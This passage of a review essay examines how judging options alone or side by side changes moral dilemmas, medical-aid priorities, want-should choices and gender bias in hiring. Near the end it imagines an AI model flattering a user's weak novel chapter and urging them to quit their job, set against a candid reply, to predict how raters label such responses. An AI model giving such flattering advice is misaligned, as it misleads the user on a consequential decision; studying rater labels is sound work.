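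Among students who said that no benefit could justify killing children, Rich's approval was 1.4 points below Julie's in separate evaluation but 1.6 points above it in joint evaluation. Across all the problems, students in joint evaluation gave lower ratings to officials who let everything be lost when the students themselves held an absolute rule (3.55) than when they didn't (3.96). Bartels suggests that people who most object to harming something may also care most about how much of it survives.

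Bartels concludes that in joint evaluation, total harm affected approval but the distinction between doing and allowing harm did not. The design can't establish this, because acting always led to less total harm than refusing. When Rich's lead over Julie grew, students may have given more weight to the 120 extra survivors, less weight to the fact that Rich caused the deaths, or both. To separate these explanations, a study would need to compare two officials whose decisions led to the same number of deaths, one by acting and one by refusing.

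The reduced effect of absolute rules is better evidence that the distinction lost influence, but it comes from 32 students, too few to show that the effect disappeared. All of them did the separate ratings first, and those ratings weren't purely separate, since each student rated both officials for every problem at different points in the same session.

The results may not apply to ordinary bystanders, because the students were judging officials. In *Accounting for Some of the Flexibility of Morally-Motivated Judgment and Decision Making* (2007), a dissertation that reports the same data, Bartels notes earlier evidence that people don't prefer inaction when they judge someone in a responsible role, such as a government administrator. The preference for allowing harm was weak even in separate evaluation, where students on average approved more of officials who acted.

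### Principles that people can put into words

Barak-Corren and colleagues propose that comparison favours principles people can state. People can judge a single case by how it feels, but they need a reason to treat two similar cases differently, and some reasons are much easier to give than others. Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006) asked people to justify their different answers to the divert and push cases. Most couldn't, and only a few clearly appealed to the intention principle. People could, however, explain that causing harm is worse than allowing it.

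The trolley results fit this proposal. The principle that people struggle to state lost nearly half of its expected support, while the two they can easily state kept or increased theirs. But "do no harm" is also very easy to state, and it lost influence when students compared the officials Rich and Julie. Being easy to state may help a principle survive comparison, but it isn't enough when another easily stated principle favours the other side.

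The officials' cases also don't test the intention principle. The children killed by the vaccine die as a side effect, so someone who follows that principle could approve of Rich's decision for the same reason they would divert a train.

Participants in these experiments didn't have to state a principle, so the link between stating a principle and choosing by it remains an inference. As Barak-Corren and colleagues acknowledge, people may know what the intention principle is and find it unconvincing, in which case the problem would be justifying the principle rather than putting it into words. An experimenter could test this by explaining the principle to half of the participants before they face the joint dilemma. The explanation should lead more of them to divert if they had only lacked the words, but should make little difference if they find the principle unconvincing.

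People can also select general principles to support conclusions they already prefer, as Uhlmann, Pizarro and colleagues found in five studies in *The motivated use of moral principles* (2009). Political liberals, for instance, were more willing to endorse sacrificing one man to save more people when the man had a stereotypically White American name. The review essay *Moral Judgement and Decision Making* (2015) gives a more charitable explanation, that people sincerely want to follow their moral beliefs but the context affects which ones they apply.

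People's choices changed when they faced both emergencies, which shouldn't have happened if principles were only excuses for fixed intuitions. Barak-Corren and colleagues take this as evidence that reasoning from principles can shape a moral judgment while people are still forming it, but the new dilemma may instead have provoked a new intuition. Either way, diverting had much more support than dropping when people saw one case, and much less when they faced both emergencies. Comparison seems to weaken moral distinctions that people feel but can't readily explain, without determining which of the principles they can explain will replace them.

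## Helping and medical choices: what counts alone, together and in a forced choice

Decisions about whom to help involve trade-offs like those in sacrificial dilemmas, but don't require killing anyone. A health service with a limited budget may have to weigh children against adults, or survival against pain.

Erlandsson (2021), in *Seven (weak and strong) helping effects systematically tested*, ran ten experiments with 9,187 people recruited online, most of them American. They read about medical projects, such as one that would treat six patients for $100,000. Some rated one project, some rated two side by side, and some had to choose which of two to carry out. Erlandsson treats this last task, called *forced choice*, as a third decision mode, though it is joint evaluation with a different response scale.

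The rating was the average of three answers from 0 to 100: how good the project seemed, how worthy of funding it was, and how much the person approved of it. Raters also allocated money, but the ratings are the better guide to the effect of mode because the allocation task differed between modes. People who saw one project read that a typical project gets 20% of the budget, while people who saw two divided the whole budget between the two projects.

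### Seven effects in three formats

A *helping effect* is a tendency to help more when the people in need or their situation has a certain feature. Erlandsson tested seven of these effects, first with two projects that treated the same number of patients. In the table, each gap is Project A's average rating minus Project B's. Brackets mark results that were not statistically significant.

| Effect | Project A against Project B | Gap, rated alone | Gap, rated together | Chose A |
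|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportion dominance | 6 of 6 patients in need against 6 of 100 | 35.0 | 22.9 | 84% |
| Proportion dominance (repeat) | 6 of 6 against 6 of 100 | 28.5 | 29.0 | 77% |
| Ingroup (family) | 3 relatives against 3 strangers | 9.1 | 7.7 | 86% |
| Ingroup (nationality) | 6 Americans against 6 Poles | (−1.7) | (3.2) | 85% |
| Identified victim (children) | 3 identified against 3 unidentified | 7.7 | 4.8 | 73% |
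| Identified victim (adults) | 3 identified against 3 unidentified | 9.9 | 5.0 | 65% |
| Existence | 6 treated now against 6 in a year | (2.8) | 23.7 | 99% |
| Age | 6 children or teenagers against 6 adults | (1.5) | 3.4 | 89% |
| Innocence | 6 with healthy habits against 6 who smoke, drink and overeat | (−1.6) | 7.3 | 81% |
| Gender | 6 women against 6 men | (−0.6) | (1.0) | 78% |

Erlandsson then made Project A treat two fewer patients than Project B:

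| Project A against Project B | Gap, rated alone | Gap, rated together | Chose A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 patients in need against 6 of 100 | 29.1 | 16.4 | (46%) |
| 4 of 5 against 6 of 100 | 23.9 | 12.5 | (38%) |
| 1 relative against 3 strangers | 6.8 | −5.0 | 70% |
| 4 Americans against 6 Poles | (−3.1) | −4.4 | (47%) |
| 1 identified child against 3 unidentified | (0.6) | −23.4 | 13% |
| 1 identified adult against 3 unidentified | (−4.0) | −27.7 | 13% |
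| 4 treated now against 6 in a year | (−1.0) | 9.5 | 80% |
| 4 children or teenagers against 6 adults | (−2.1) | (−2.6) | (60%) |
| 4 with healthy habits against 6 without | (−0.7) | −6.5 | (59%) |
| 4 women against 6 men | (−3.9) | −7.9 | 31% |

*Beneficiary effects in prosocial decision making* (2023), a review of this research, explains why both versions matter. If people favor patients with a certain feature only when the numbers are equal, the feature may be just a tiebreaker, but if they favor those patients even when it means treating fewer people, the feature matters more to them than treating the extra patients.

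### Six patients or six per cent

People find it hard to judge the number of patients a project treats when they have no other number to compare it with. Each Project A came in two versions that differed only in the number treated, so we can measure how much that number mattered in separate and joint evaluation. Treating two fewer patients lowered Project A's rating by an average of 4.5 points when people saw it alone, and reduced its lead over Project B by an average of 14.7 points when they saw the two together. The difference in patients mattered more in joint evaluation in all ten experiments, which is good evidence for evaluability.

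By contrast, the share of people rescued had a large effect even in separate evaluation. A project that treated all four patients in need scored 29 points higher than one that treated six out of 100, probably because a percentage has a known top and bottom, so 100% looks good and 6% looks poor without a comparison. When people saw both projects, the first project's lead roughly halved, and it disappeared in forced choice.

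Evaluability explains the other features less well. Age, innocence and whether treatment came now or later affected ratings only in joint evaluation, and Erlandsson concludes that these features are hard to evaluate alone. But people know what a child is without needing a comparison, and nobody measured how easily participants could judge these features. Category-bound normalization could also explain the result, if people who read only about sick children compared the project with other projects for sick children.

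### Fewer now, but not fewer with names

People accept some reasons for treating fewer patients more readily than others. When they had to choose, 80% preferred treating four patients now to treating six in a year, but only 13% preferred treating one identified patient to treating three unidentified ones. Erlandsson attributes the difference to justifiability, since people can defend helping those who are suffering now, but few think that being identified makes a patient more valuable.

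The comparison isn't quite fair, because choosing the identified patient meant treating a third as many people, while choosing treatment now meant treating two thirds as many. It is fairer to compare choices that involved the same numbers of patients. When the choice was between one patient and three, 70% chose the one if that patient was a relative, but only 13% did if the patient was an identified stranger. When the choice was between four and six, 80% chose the four if they would be treated now, 47% if they were Americans and 31% if they were women. So people will give up more patients for some features than for others.

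Participants may also have chosen to treat people now because they worried that some patients would die while waiting. In the online supplementary material, both projects listed 100 patients who currently needed treatment, but one could start at once and the other in about a year. A choice based on that worry would show concern about the delay, not a belief that future lives matter less.

Justifiability also predicts that identification will matter less in joint evaluation. The ratings fit this prediction, as the gap fell from 7.7 to 4.8 points for children and from 9.9 to 5.0 for adults. But identified patients still had a small lead when people compared equal numbers, perhaps because favouring them then didn't mean saving fewer people.

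### A preference that appears when ties are forbidden

When 75 people rated the project for six women and the project for six men side by side, 34 gave them equal ratings. When they divided the budget, 63 split it evenly. But of the 80 people who had to choose, 62 chose the women. Erlandsson offered a random number generator to anyone who thought the projects equally good, but did not record how many people used it.

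How people broke ties could explain the whole difference. Among the raters, 22 favoured the women and 19 favoured the men. If everyone who rated the projects equally had chosen the women, their share would have been 75%, close to the 78% in forced choice.

An earlier study found the same pattern within individuals. Erlandsson, Lindkvist and colleagues (2020), in *Moral preferences in helping dilemmas expressed by matching and forced choice*, asked people to match two projects by filling in a number of patients. Later, the same people chose between the projects they had made equal. The table shows two of the dilemmas:

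| Participants | Valued women and men equally | Of those, chose women | Valued compatriots and foreigners equally | Of those, chose compatriots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swedes (940 matched; 150 chose at least a month later) | 88% | 84% | 76% | 94% |
| Americans (435, who chose right after matching) | 95% | 82% | 81% | 90% |

People who were truly indifferent should have split about evenly. The Americans did when they chose between two identical projects, with 47% picking one of them. If indifferent people choose at random and nobody deliberately favoured men, about 65% of the Americans who had valued the sexes equally chose the women deliberately.

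Erlandsson and colleagues suggest, while calling the idea speculative, that people want to express the view they can most easily defend, which is that women and men are equally valuable. When the format rules out that answer, people give the next most defensible one, which is to help the women. Alternatively, many people may have a real preference for helping women that is too slight to show up in a rating or a number of patients.

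This matters for any label that forbids ties. The ratings show almost no difference between women and men, and most people chose six men over four women. But when forced to choose between six women and six men, 78% chose the women, and someone who saw only those choices might conclude that people value women's lives more. A reward model trained only on forced choices between equal numbers could learn a preference that most raters would reject if they could answer "equal".

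Forced choices are also a poor guide to how strong a preference is. In joint ratings, children scored only 3 points higher than adults, yet 89% chose the children. In the repeat of the proportion experiment, the project that treated everyone in need scored 29 points higher, but only 77% chose it. A choice records which option someone prefers but not by how much, so many slight preferences for the same option can produce a larger majority than fewer strong ones.

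Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, found an even larger effect of allowing ties. They asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how self-driving cars should behave when someone has to die. When people had to favour one sex, 87.7% chose to save women. When another group could also choose to treat women and men equally, 97.9% chose equal treatment. Bigman and Gray were criticising the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which millions of people chose whom a self-driving car should spare.

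Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), the researchers behind the Moral Machine, objected in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* that Bigman and Gray's options for unequal treatment mentioned killing, while the option for equal treatment did not. When Bigman and Gray changed the wording in a second study, support for equal treatment fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions but remained at 92.6% for gender.

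Awad and colleagues also had data from 585,531 users who could set a slider anywhere between two groups, including the midpoint. The midpoint was the most common setting for women versus men, but not for young versus old people or for larger versus smaller groups. Some preferences therefore remain when ties are allowed, and allowing ties helps separate the preferences people endorse from those they express only when they have to choose.

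### When the choice contradicts the ratings

People who saw only one project rated it higher if it helped one relative than if it helped three strangers, but people who saw both projects rated the one for the strangers higher. Ties can't explain this result, which is a full joint-separate reversal on a single response scale. However, the joint result only just reached significance (p = .046) and did not appear when people allocated money.

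Of the people forced to choose, 70% saved the relative. Of the 72 who rated both projects, 42 favoured the strangers, 24 favoured the relative and six rated the two equally. Even if all six had chosen the relative, the relative's share would have been only 42%. So unless the two groups happened to differ, switching from rating to choosing must have done more than remove ties.

Prominence may explain this result if family is the most important attribute. Participants may also have answered a different question when forced to choose, since someone can think a project for three strangers deserves funding more and still be unwilling to let their own relative go untreated. Prominence also fits the results for age and innocence, because forced choice favoured children and people with healthy habits more than the ratings did. Forced choice both changes the task and removes ties, so Erlandsson's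 experiments can't fully separate the effects of these two changes.

### Survival against suffering

Lemli and Landy studied pairs of cancer treatments that set survival against relief from a symptom such as chest pain, depression or mouth sores. Most people would accept both as good reasons for choosing a treatment. They report a total sample of 500, but their three main analyses cover 413 people.

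| Study | People | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 149 | Matching against choosing or rating, in different people | Favoured higher survival in 85% of pairs when matching and 60% when choosing or rating |
| 2 | 138 | The same tasks, in the same people | 59% when matching and 44% when choosing or rating |
| 3 | 126 | Rating pairs together against rating programmes one after another | Higher survival led by about 1.1 points together; no significant difference one after another (p = .89) |

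Lemli and Landy describe all three results as preference reversals, but the average preference switched from one option to the other only in Study 2. In Study 1, people favoured higher survival in every task, and in Study 3 they showed a preference in only one mode. Study 3 produced no reversal even though Lemli and Landy had used pretests to pick symptoms that made people prefer the gentler programme when they saw programmes one at a time. Seeing programmes one after another isn't purely separate evaluation, though, and this probably weakened the effect of mode.

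On average, people in Study 2 switched towards higher survival when matching in about 29% of pairs, and the other way in about 17%. If inattention causes equal numbers of switches in both directions, the difference of 12 percentage points is a better measure of the task's effect than the 29%. People who did better on a test of analytic thinking showed the predicted reversal less often, but the correlation was weak (r = −.25).

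Many people failed a comprehension check in which one programme was better in both respects. Lemli and Landy excluded 102 of 251 people from Study 1 and 123 of 249 from Study 3. Including everyone did not materially change the results of Study 3.

Study 3 fits evaluability, because the survival rate mattered more when people could compare two rates. This is consistent with Erlandsson's finding that people can easily judge a percentage alone. Erlandsson's percentages were far apart, at 80% or 100% against 6%, while the survival rates in each pair differed by at most 12 points. Knowing that a scale runs from 0 to 100 helps people recognise a very low figure, but it doesn't help them judge whether 12 points is a lot.

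Justifiability explains little about these pairs, since survival and freedom from pain are both defensible reasons. The matching results still count against prominence unless relief from symptoms is the more important attribute, a possibility Lemli and Landy leave open. They propose instead that people use simple strategies when they choose between programmes, rate them or see them one at a time, and more careful, numerical strategies when they match programmes or see them together. But under this proposal, rating two programmes together counts as a simple task in Study 1 and a careful one in Study 3, though people did much the same thing in each. The proposal works only if rating a pair takes more thought than rating programmes one at a time and less than matching.

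Lemli and Landy found no significant difference between choosing and rating in either study that compared them, but they left out every pair that someone had rated equally. In Erlandsson's gender experiment, the choices of people who gave equal ratings could account for the whole difference between choosing and rating. The two methods may therefore agree among people who have a preference but give very different results when many people have none.

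## Tempting options and principled options

In many decisions, people feel drawn to one option while thinking they ought to take another. Bazerman, Tenbrunsel and Wade-Benzoni (1998), in *Negotiating with Yourself and Losing*, proposed that this conflict explains a group of joint-separate reversals. According to their *want-should account*, people lean toward the tempting option when they consider each option alone, and toward the option they think they should take when they compare the two.

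### Two selves and one decision

The account describes people as if they had two selves, a "want self" that is emotional and impulsive and a "should self" that is cool and reasoned. Someone considering a single option has little need to justify taking it, so they tend to follow their feelings. When there is a second option, they have a trade-off to think about and a decision to defend. For example, people may feel more enthusiasm for a baby polar bear charity than for a malaria research charity when they consider each alone, but most people who have to choose between them feel more obliged to save human lives.

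This example comes from Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2008), in *Harnessing Our Inner Angels and Demons*, who also give a more exact definition. It uses *utility*, meaning how much good a person gets from an option. Option W is the "want" and option S the "should" if both of these hold:

u₀(W) > u₀(S)

Σ δᵗ uₜ(W) < Σ δᵗ uₜ(S), summed over all future periods t = 1, 2, 3, …

Here u₀ is the immediate utility, uₜ is the utility in period t, and δ is a number just below 1 that discounts later periods. Pizza gives most people more pleasure tonight than salad does, but salad does them more good later. Under this definition, either can be the better choice, depending on which has the higher total.

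Suppose pizza is worth 6 now and 4 later, while salad is worth 2 now and 10 later. Salad has the higher total, 12 against 10, but someone who gives future benefits only half weight will value the pizza at 8 and the salad at 7. The salad wins only if the weight on future benefits is above two-thirds. Milkman and colleagues use such a weight, from a model by the economist David Laibson, to explain why people plan to diet next week but not today. A joint-separate reversal would occur if comparing the options raised the weight from below two-thirds to above it.

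Under the evaluability hypothesis, by contrast, an attribute gains weight in comparison because people can't tell whether its value is good or bad when they see it alone. The two explanations make different predictions when both options are easy to judge alone. Most people know what chocolate cake and fruit salad are like, so the evaluability hypothesis predicts little change between separate and joint evaluation, while the want-should account predicts that fruit salad will gain from the comparison.

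Shiv and Fedorikhin (1999) used these two snacks to study how thinking affects temptation. In their experiment, which Milkman and colleagues describe, 63% of people chose the cake while memorising a seven-digit number, but only 42% did while memorising a two-digit number. This result supports the idea that people need some spare attention to resist temptation. The experiment doesn't test the effect of comparison, because everyone saw both snacks.

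### More money, and more still for someone else

The account's central evidence is about money. In the neighbours' dispute described at the start, people rated the equal settlement higher when they judged each settlement alone, but preferred the larger, unequal one when they compared the two. Bazerman, Loewenstein and White (1992) concluded in *Reversals of Preference in Allocation Decisions* that people care more about how they do relative to others when judging a single outcome, and more about their own payoff when choosing between outcomes.

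Bazerman, Schroth and colleagues found a similar reversal with job offers in *The inconsistent role of comparison others and procedural justice* (1994). They asked MBA students about hypothetical jobs. One paid $75,000, the same as their classmates would get. Another paid $85,000, but their classmates would get $95,000. Students who considered the jobs separately were more likely to accept the one with equal pay, while the large majority of those who compared them preferred the higher salary. Reversals also occurred when offers differed in *procedural justice*, or how fairly the company makes its decisions, instead of in equality of pay.

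Hsee and colleagues explain both studies by evaluability. People can't easily tell whether $500 is a good settlement, but they can see at once whether it is equal. This is less convincing for the job offers, because MBA students know roughly what graduates earn. Hsee and colleagues concede that the salaries weren't hard to judge alone, and suggest that the comparison made them easier still. That may be true, but if the explanation covers even familiar salaries, it is hard to say what result would count against it.

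Bazerman et al. (1999), in *Explaining how preferences change across joint versus separate evaluation*, review the evidence and try to integrate three competing explanations. To find out how much each one contributes, an experimenter could tell people the usual range of settlements in disputes like the neighbours'. If the reversal happens because people can't judge $500 alone, this information should shrink the reversal, as it did when Hsee told students the range of distortion for CD players. If the reversal happens because people immediately dislike unequal treatment, it should stay about the same size.

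### Which option is the "should"?

In the dispute and the job offers, people gave up equality for money when they compared the options. This fits the want-should account only if money is the "should" and concern for relative pay is the "want". Milkman and colleagues label them that way because they argue that a larger payoff brings more long-run utility, while an equal settlement spares people the immediate displeasure of getting less than a neighbour.

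The opposite labels seem just as natural. Many people would call a bigger salary tempting and turning down an unfair employer a matter of principle. With those labels, the results contradict the account, because the principled option did better when the options were judged separately and the tempting one did better when they were compared.

Milkman and colleagues apply their labels to several other reversals as well:

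| Pair | The "want" | The "should" |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours' dispute | $500 each | $600 for oneself, $800 for the neighbour |
| Job offers | $75,000, with equal pay for peers | $85,000, with $95,000 for peers |
| Personal and public goods | A video recorder | Cleaner air |
| Charities | Protecting wildlife | Protecting human health |
| Political candidates | A clean record and 1,000 jobs | A misdemeanour and 5,000 jobs |
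| Dictionaries | 10,000 entries, like new | 20,000 entries, torn cover |

In every row, the "should" is the option that did better in joint evaluation. All of these experiments were finished before the account appeared in 1998, so the labels came after the results. The label for self-interest also varies. A person's own money is the "should" in the first two rows, but their own entertainment is the "want" when the alternative is cleaner air.

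Milkman and colleagues could reply that the labels depend on timing, since money lasts and the enjoyment of a new video recorder fades. But their definition doesn't obviously give the label they want in the job study. Someone who resents earning $10,000 less than their classmates may resent it every payday for years, and those feelings count as future utility too. The label depends on whether the extra salary makes up for them, which is a question for people in such jobs.

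Hsee and his co-authors, including Bazerman, raise the same problem with the two programmers. Nobody could say in advance whether an employer wants good grades but feels they should prefer experience, or the reverse. They also note that the account doesn't explain why telling people the range of distortion removed the reversal for CD players. They still think the account may explain cases where money conflicts with fairness.

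Researchers have a similar dispute about the *ultimatum game*. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If it is rejected, both get nothing. Many people reject offers below 20%, and Bieleke, Gollwitzer and colleagues (2017) note that most researchers read this as a preference for fair treatment. Kirk et al. (2011), in *Self regulation in ultimatum bargaining*, instead treat making the most money as the goal of the task and competing impulses as intrusions, which makes fairness a temptation by definition.

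*Cognitive reflection predicts the acceptance of unfair ultimatum game offers* gives the stipulation some independent support. If people who tend to check their first intuitions are more likely to accept an unfair offer, rejecting it may be the more impulsive response. However, an impulsive response can still express a moral principle, and people who accept after reflection may think accepting is sensible without thinking it is right. Bazerman and colleagues themselves warn that the want self is sometimes correct, because a gut feeling can carry information that is hard to put into words.

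### If fairness is the moral consideration

The word "should" can refer to prudence or to morality. Milkman and colleagues define it in terms of prudence, since they consider only the utility of the person choosing. A moral option therefore counts as a "should" option only if it benefits that person later, for example through the pride they feel when they remember voting for a petrol tax.

If fairness is what matters morally in the job study, comparing the offers led students to give it less weight and their own income more. The account could still be right about prudence, but it would give no reason to expect comparison to favour the moral option.

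One could avoid this conclusion by saying that the students were envious. As Hsee and colleagues describe the neighbours' dispute, the neighbour always received at least as much as the participant, so dislike of inequality and dislike of being worse off predict the same answers. Offering some people $800 while the neighbour gets $600 would help to separate these motives, because a person who values equality should object to that settlement, while an envious person should welcome it.

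Envy is less likely to explain how students responded to the offers that differed in procedural justice, since a student can object to an unfair company without earning less than anyone. These offers are the stronger evidence that comparison can weaken a principle. But the students said which job they would take, and someone can accept a job at a company they consider unfair.

### Letting other people supply the labels

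Researchers can avoid choosing the labels themselves by asking people outside the main experiment to choose them. Milkman and colleagues describe several studies that did this. For one on DVD rentals, survey respondents rated how far each of 500 films was one they wanted to watch or one they felt they should watch. Customers kept the "should" films longer. For another, Rogers and Bazerman asked people whether they wanted to support various policies and whether they felt they should. The "should" policies, such as a higher petrol price to cut pollution, got more support when they would take effect later.

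These studies show that people can label options consistently and that the labels predict behaviour. *What we want to do versus what we think we should do* (O'Connor, De Dreu and colleagues, 2002) reports that people's behaviour is closer to what they want to do than to what they think they should do. But the film and policy studies varied time, so the effect of comparison has to be tested separately.

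Okada (2005), in *Justification Effects on Consumer Choice of Hedonic and Utilitarian Goods*, came closer, using pleasurable and practical goods. Okada distinguishes these from wants and shoulds because neither kind does obvious harm later. In a field study, a restaurant offered a rich cheesecake, then a low-fat one, then both, on three successive Tuesdays. All 25 people in a pretest had called the rich cheesecake more pleasurable and the low-fat one more practical.

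When the restaurant offered only one of the two desserts, 26 of 86 customers ordered the rich cheesecake and 23 of 83 ordered the low-fat one. When it offered both, about 87 customers ordered 18 rich cheesecakes and 30 low-fat ones. Okada reports this second difference as significant, but the test used assumes that the two sets of orders came from separate groups of diners. If each diner ordered at most one dessert, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in ten. However, the low-fat cheesecake sold out that night, so the true preference for it may have been stronger.

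Okada then asked 80 students about a $50 restaurant voucher and a $50 grocery voucher in four sessions held three weeks apart. All 30 people in a pilot study had rated the restaurant voucher as more pleasurable. The students rated each voucher on its own, chose between them, and said which they would hope for if a friend were choosing for them.

| Task | Restaurant voucher | Grocery voucher |
|---|---|---|
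| Rating alone, from 0 to 18 | 12.7 | 11.2 |
| Own choice | 44% | 56% |
| Hoped-for choice by a friend | 59% | 41% |

The restaurant voucher's lead in the ratings was significant, but the grocery voucher's lead in the choices was not, so the evidence for a full reversal is weak. The response scale also changed from rating to choosing. Because the same students did every task, the experiment can show individual reversals. Of the 47 students who rated the restaurant voucher higher, 19 (40%) chose the grocery voucher, compared with three (16%) of the 19 who rated the grocery voucher higher but chose the restaurant voucher.

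The friend's choice is the most informative part because neither the mode nor the scale changed. Students saw both vouchers and picked one in either case, yet 12 more of them favoured the restaurant when a friend was choosing. Okada concludes that the grocery voucher gained from the need to justify a choice, since students had just as much reason to reflect in both cases. This suggests that comparing options makes people less likely to pick the tempting one mainly when they feel responsible for the result. Alternatively, a friend's choice may feel like a gift, and people enjoy getting treats as gifts.

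### A pleasing answer beside a principled one

Suppose someone asks an AI model whether to quit their job to finish a novel, and includes a weak first chapter. One response praises the chapter and encourages them to quit. Another says kindly that the chapter needs a lot of work and advises keeping the job. The want-should account predicts that the pleasing response will do better when raters score each response separately, and the candid one will do better in pairwise preference labels.

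This is only a prediction. Okada's voucher study is the closest test, but it didn't involve AI models or moral principles. Raters, unlike diners, may also feel little temptation in either evaluation mode, because the praise isn't for them.

The prediction also depends on which response raters see as tempting and which as principled. A rater who believes their job is to reward whatever satisfies the user may think they should pick the praise, and comparison would then favour it. To test the account fairly, researchers would first need to ask a separate group which response they would like to pick and which they feel they should pick. Other raters could then score the responses from 1 to 7, alone or side by side, with half of each group expecting to explain their scores. If the need to justify a choice causes the effect, the candid response should gain most among raters who see both responses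 and expect to explain their scores.

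## Stereotypes: judging a person alone or beside others

Nobody can check whether a juror was right to award $1 million or a student was right to take the higher salary. Hiring decisions are sometimes easier to check, because we can see how well the person hired does the work. In *When Performance Trumps Gender Bias*, Bohnet, van Geen and Bazerman (2015) used such decisions to test whether employers rely less on stereotypes about men and women when they see two candidates together.

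### Hiring someone to add numbers

The experiment began with 180 students who earned money by doing two rounds of a task. Eighty added up sets of five two-digit numbers, and 100 searched a grid of letters for hidden words. Men and women did not differ significantly on either task, although people tend to think that men are better at maths and women are better with words. A student's first-round score predicted their second-round score much better than their sex did. Each extra correct answer in the first round went with about 0.85 more in the second round for the sums and 0.71 more for the words.

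Other students then played the employers. They earned $1 for every correct answer the person they hired had given in the second round, but saw only the first-round score. In separate evaluation, an employer saw one man or woman and could hire that person or take someone at random from the pool. In joint evaluation, an employer saw a man and a woman and could hire either one or take someone at random. In every pair, one person had scored 10 and the other 9. All the employers knew the average was 10.

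The main analysis covers 202 employers who saw one candidate and 126 who saw two. (The 2012 working paper by Bohnet and colleagues also gives a total of 554 employers, which doesn't match these figures even after adding the 110 people in a control experiment.)

| Employers who hired | Saw one candidate | Saw a man and a woman |
|---|---|---|
| A candidate of the sex favoured by the stereotype (both tasks) | 66% | 32% |
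| The man who scored 9 at sums | 65% | 3% |
| The woman who scored 10 at sums | 44% | 57% |
| The candidate who scored below average (both tasks) | 51% | 8% |

Employers who saw two candidates had three options instead of two, so most of the percentages in the right-hand column would be lower even if everyone chose at random. But in joint evaluation, employers were almost equally likely to hire the sex favoured by the stereotype (32%) and the other sex (31%).

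Bohnet and colleagues also estimated how much each attribute affected a candidate's chance of getting the job. In separate evaluation, belonging to the favoured sex added about 17 percentage points. Scoring 10 instead of 9 added about 10 points, but this effect was not statistically significant. In joint evaluation, the favoured sex added 1 point and the higher score added 46.

The evidence that employers gave more weight to scores is very strong, but the evidence that they gave less weight to sex is weaker, because the estimated change was 15 to 18 points with a standard error of 11. No pair had equal scores, so the experiment can't show whether employers would have used sex to break a tie, as many people did when Erlandsson made them choose between projects for women and projects for men.

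On the sums task, employers who saw only one candidate favoured the man who scored 9 over the woman who scored 10, while those who saw both strongly favoured the woman. The result for separate evaluation is less certain. If the 202 employers were spread evenly over the eight conditions, each percentage comes from about 25 people, and chance would produce a gap of that size about one time in eight. On the word search, scores mattered in both separate and joint evaluation.

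Because the second-round scores were known, the experiment has a standard of accuracy that most moral cases lack. No later result shows whether Moss's spill or Reed's lie deserved more blame. In the experiment, hiring the person who scored 9 was a mistake on average, since a random draw had a higher expected score. Far fewer employers made this mistake in joint evaluation. Turning down the woman who scored 10 was not a mistake by this standard, because a random draw was about as good. It could still be unfair to her, which the employer's earnings don't measure.

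### Filling in a noisy score

A first-round score is partly luck, so an employer has to guess how well the candidate will do in the second round, and may rely on a belief about men or women to do so. In the control experiment, 110 employers each saw one candidate's second-round score, so they had nothing to guess. They hired 46% of candidates from the favoured sex and 43% of those from the other. Bohnet and colleagues conclude that employers in the main experiment acted on beliefs about performance, not on a dislike of, say, women doing maths. That seems likely, but the control experiment was too small to rule out a hiring gap as large as the one in the main experiment.

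A simple formula shows how such a belief enters the estimate:

Expected score = w × first-round score + (1 − w) × believed group average

w = V / (V + N)

Here V is the variance of skill within the group and N is the variance that luck adds to a score. As N grows, w shrinks and the belief about the group matters more.

Suppose an employer believes that men average 11.5 sums and women 8.5, and that w is 0.5. The man who scored 9 then has an expected score of 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 11.5 = 10.25, and the woman who scored 10 has 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 8.5 = 9.25. A random draw has an expected score of 10, so the employer hires the man if he is the only candidate and turns the woman down if she is. The employer should still hire the man when the two are side by side, because an employer who is certain of the group averages learns nothing about one candidate from the other's score, and neither expected score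 changes.

The second candidate does add information if the employer is unsure about the groups. Bohnet and colleagues model each score as also being evidence about men or women in general. Suppose the employer expects men to beat the pool average by 0.5 and women to fall short of it by 0.5, but gives this belief no more weight than a single score.

- If the employer sees only the woman who scored 10, her score suggests that women don't fall short at all. Averaging 0.5 and 0 gives a new shortfall of 0.25, so the employer expects her to score 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 9.75 = 9.875 and takes the random draw.
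- If the employer also sees the man who scored 9, his score suggests that men are 1 point below average. Averaging 0.5, 0 and −1 gives about −0.17, so women now seem slightly better than men. The woman's expected score rises to about 10.08, and she gets the job.

Everyone knew the average score, so the second score can't have helped by showing the employer what was typical. It would help in that way an employer who, like the students who had to rate Jane's exam result, didn't know what a typical score was. The model also assumes that the employer treats both candidates as random draws. The employer learns nothing about the groups from a second candidate whom someone picked to make the first look good.

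The result for the sums is hard to reconcile with the model. In the model, an employer who sees both candidates and prefers the woman to a random draw must have concluded that men are no better than women. The man's 9 alone would have been enough for that conclusion, so the same employer would never hire him when he was the only candidate. Yet 65% of employers hired him alone and 57% hired her from the pair. These add up to more than 100%, so if the two groups were alike, some employers would have made both choices, which the model rules out.

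The groups were small, and the model leaves out dislike of risk, which could lead someone to prefer any known candidate to a random draw. If neither of these explains the result, comparison must have changed how employers used what they already knew. One possible reason is that it is hard to justify hiring the person who scored 9 when the person who scored 10 is also available.

### Comparisons that leave the bias in place

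There seems to be no published direct replication of the experiment, but related studies show that comparing candidates doesn't by itself prevent stereotyping. Reuben, Sapienza and Zingales (2014), in *How Stereotypes Impair Women's Careers in Science*, also had students hire people to do sums, and always showed them two candidates at once. When the students knew only what the candidates looked like, they picked the man in 66% of 507 choices between a man and a woman, according to Physics World's *the cost of stereotypes*. They had no scores to compare, so they could still rely on the stereotype.

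Reuben and colleagues found that telling employers how the candidates had performed reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. The earlier experiment estimated only a 1-point effect of sex in joint evaluation, but the standard error was 7 points, so a modest bias could have remained there too.

Evaluators who compare candidates can also favour women. *Women have substantial advantage in STEM faculty hiring* reports that evaluators prefer women for science and technology posts, except when the women compete against more accomplished men. It argues that bias against women is most likely when evaluators lack information about candidates' competence or aren't experienced professionals.

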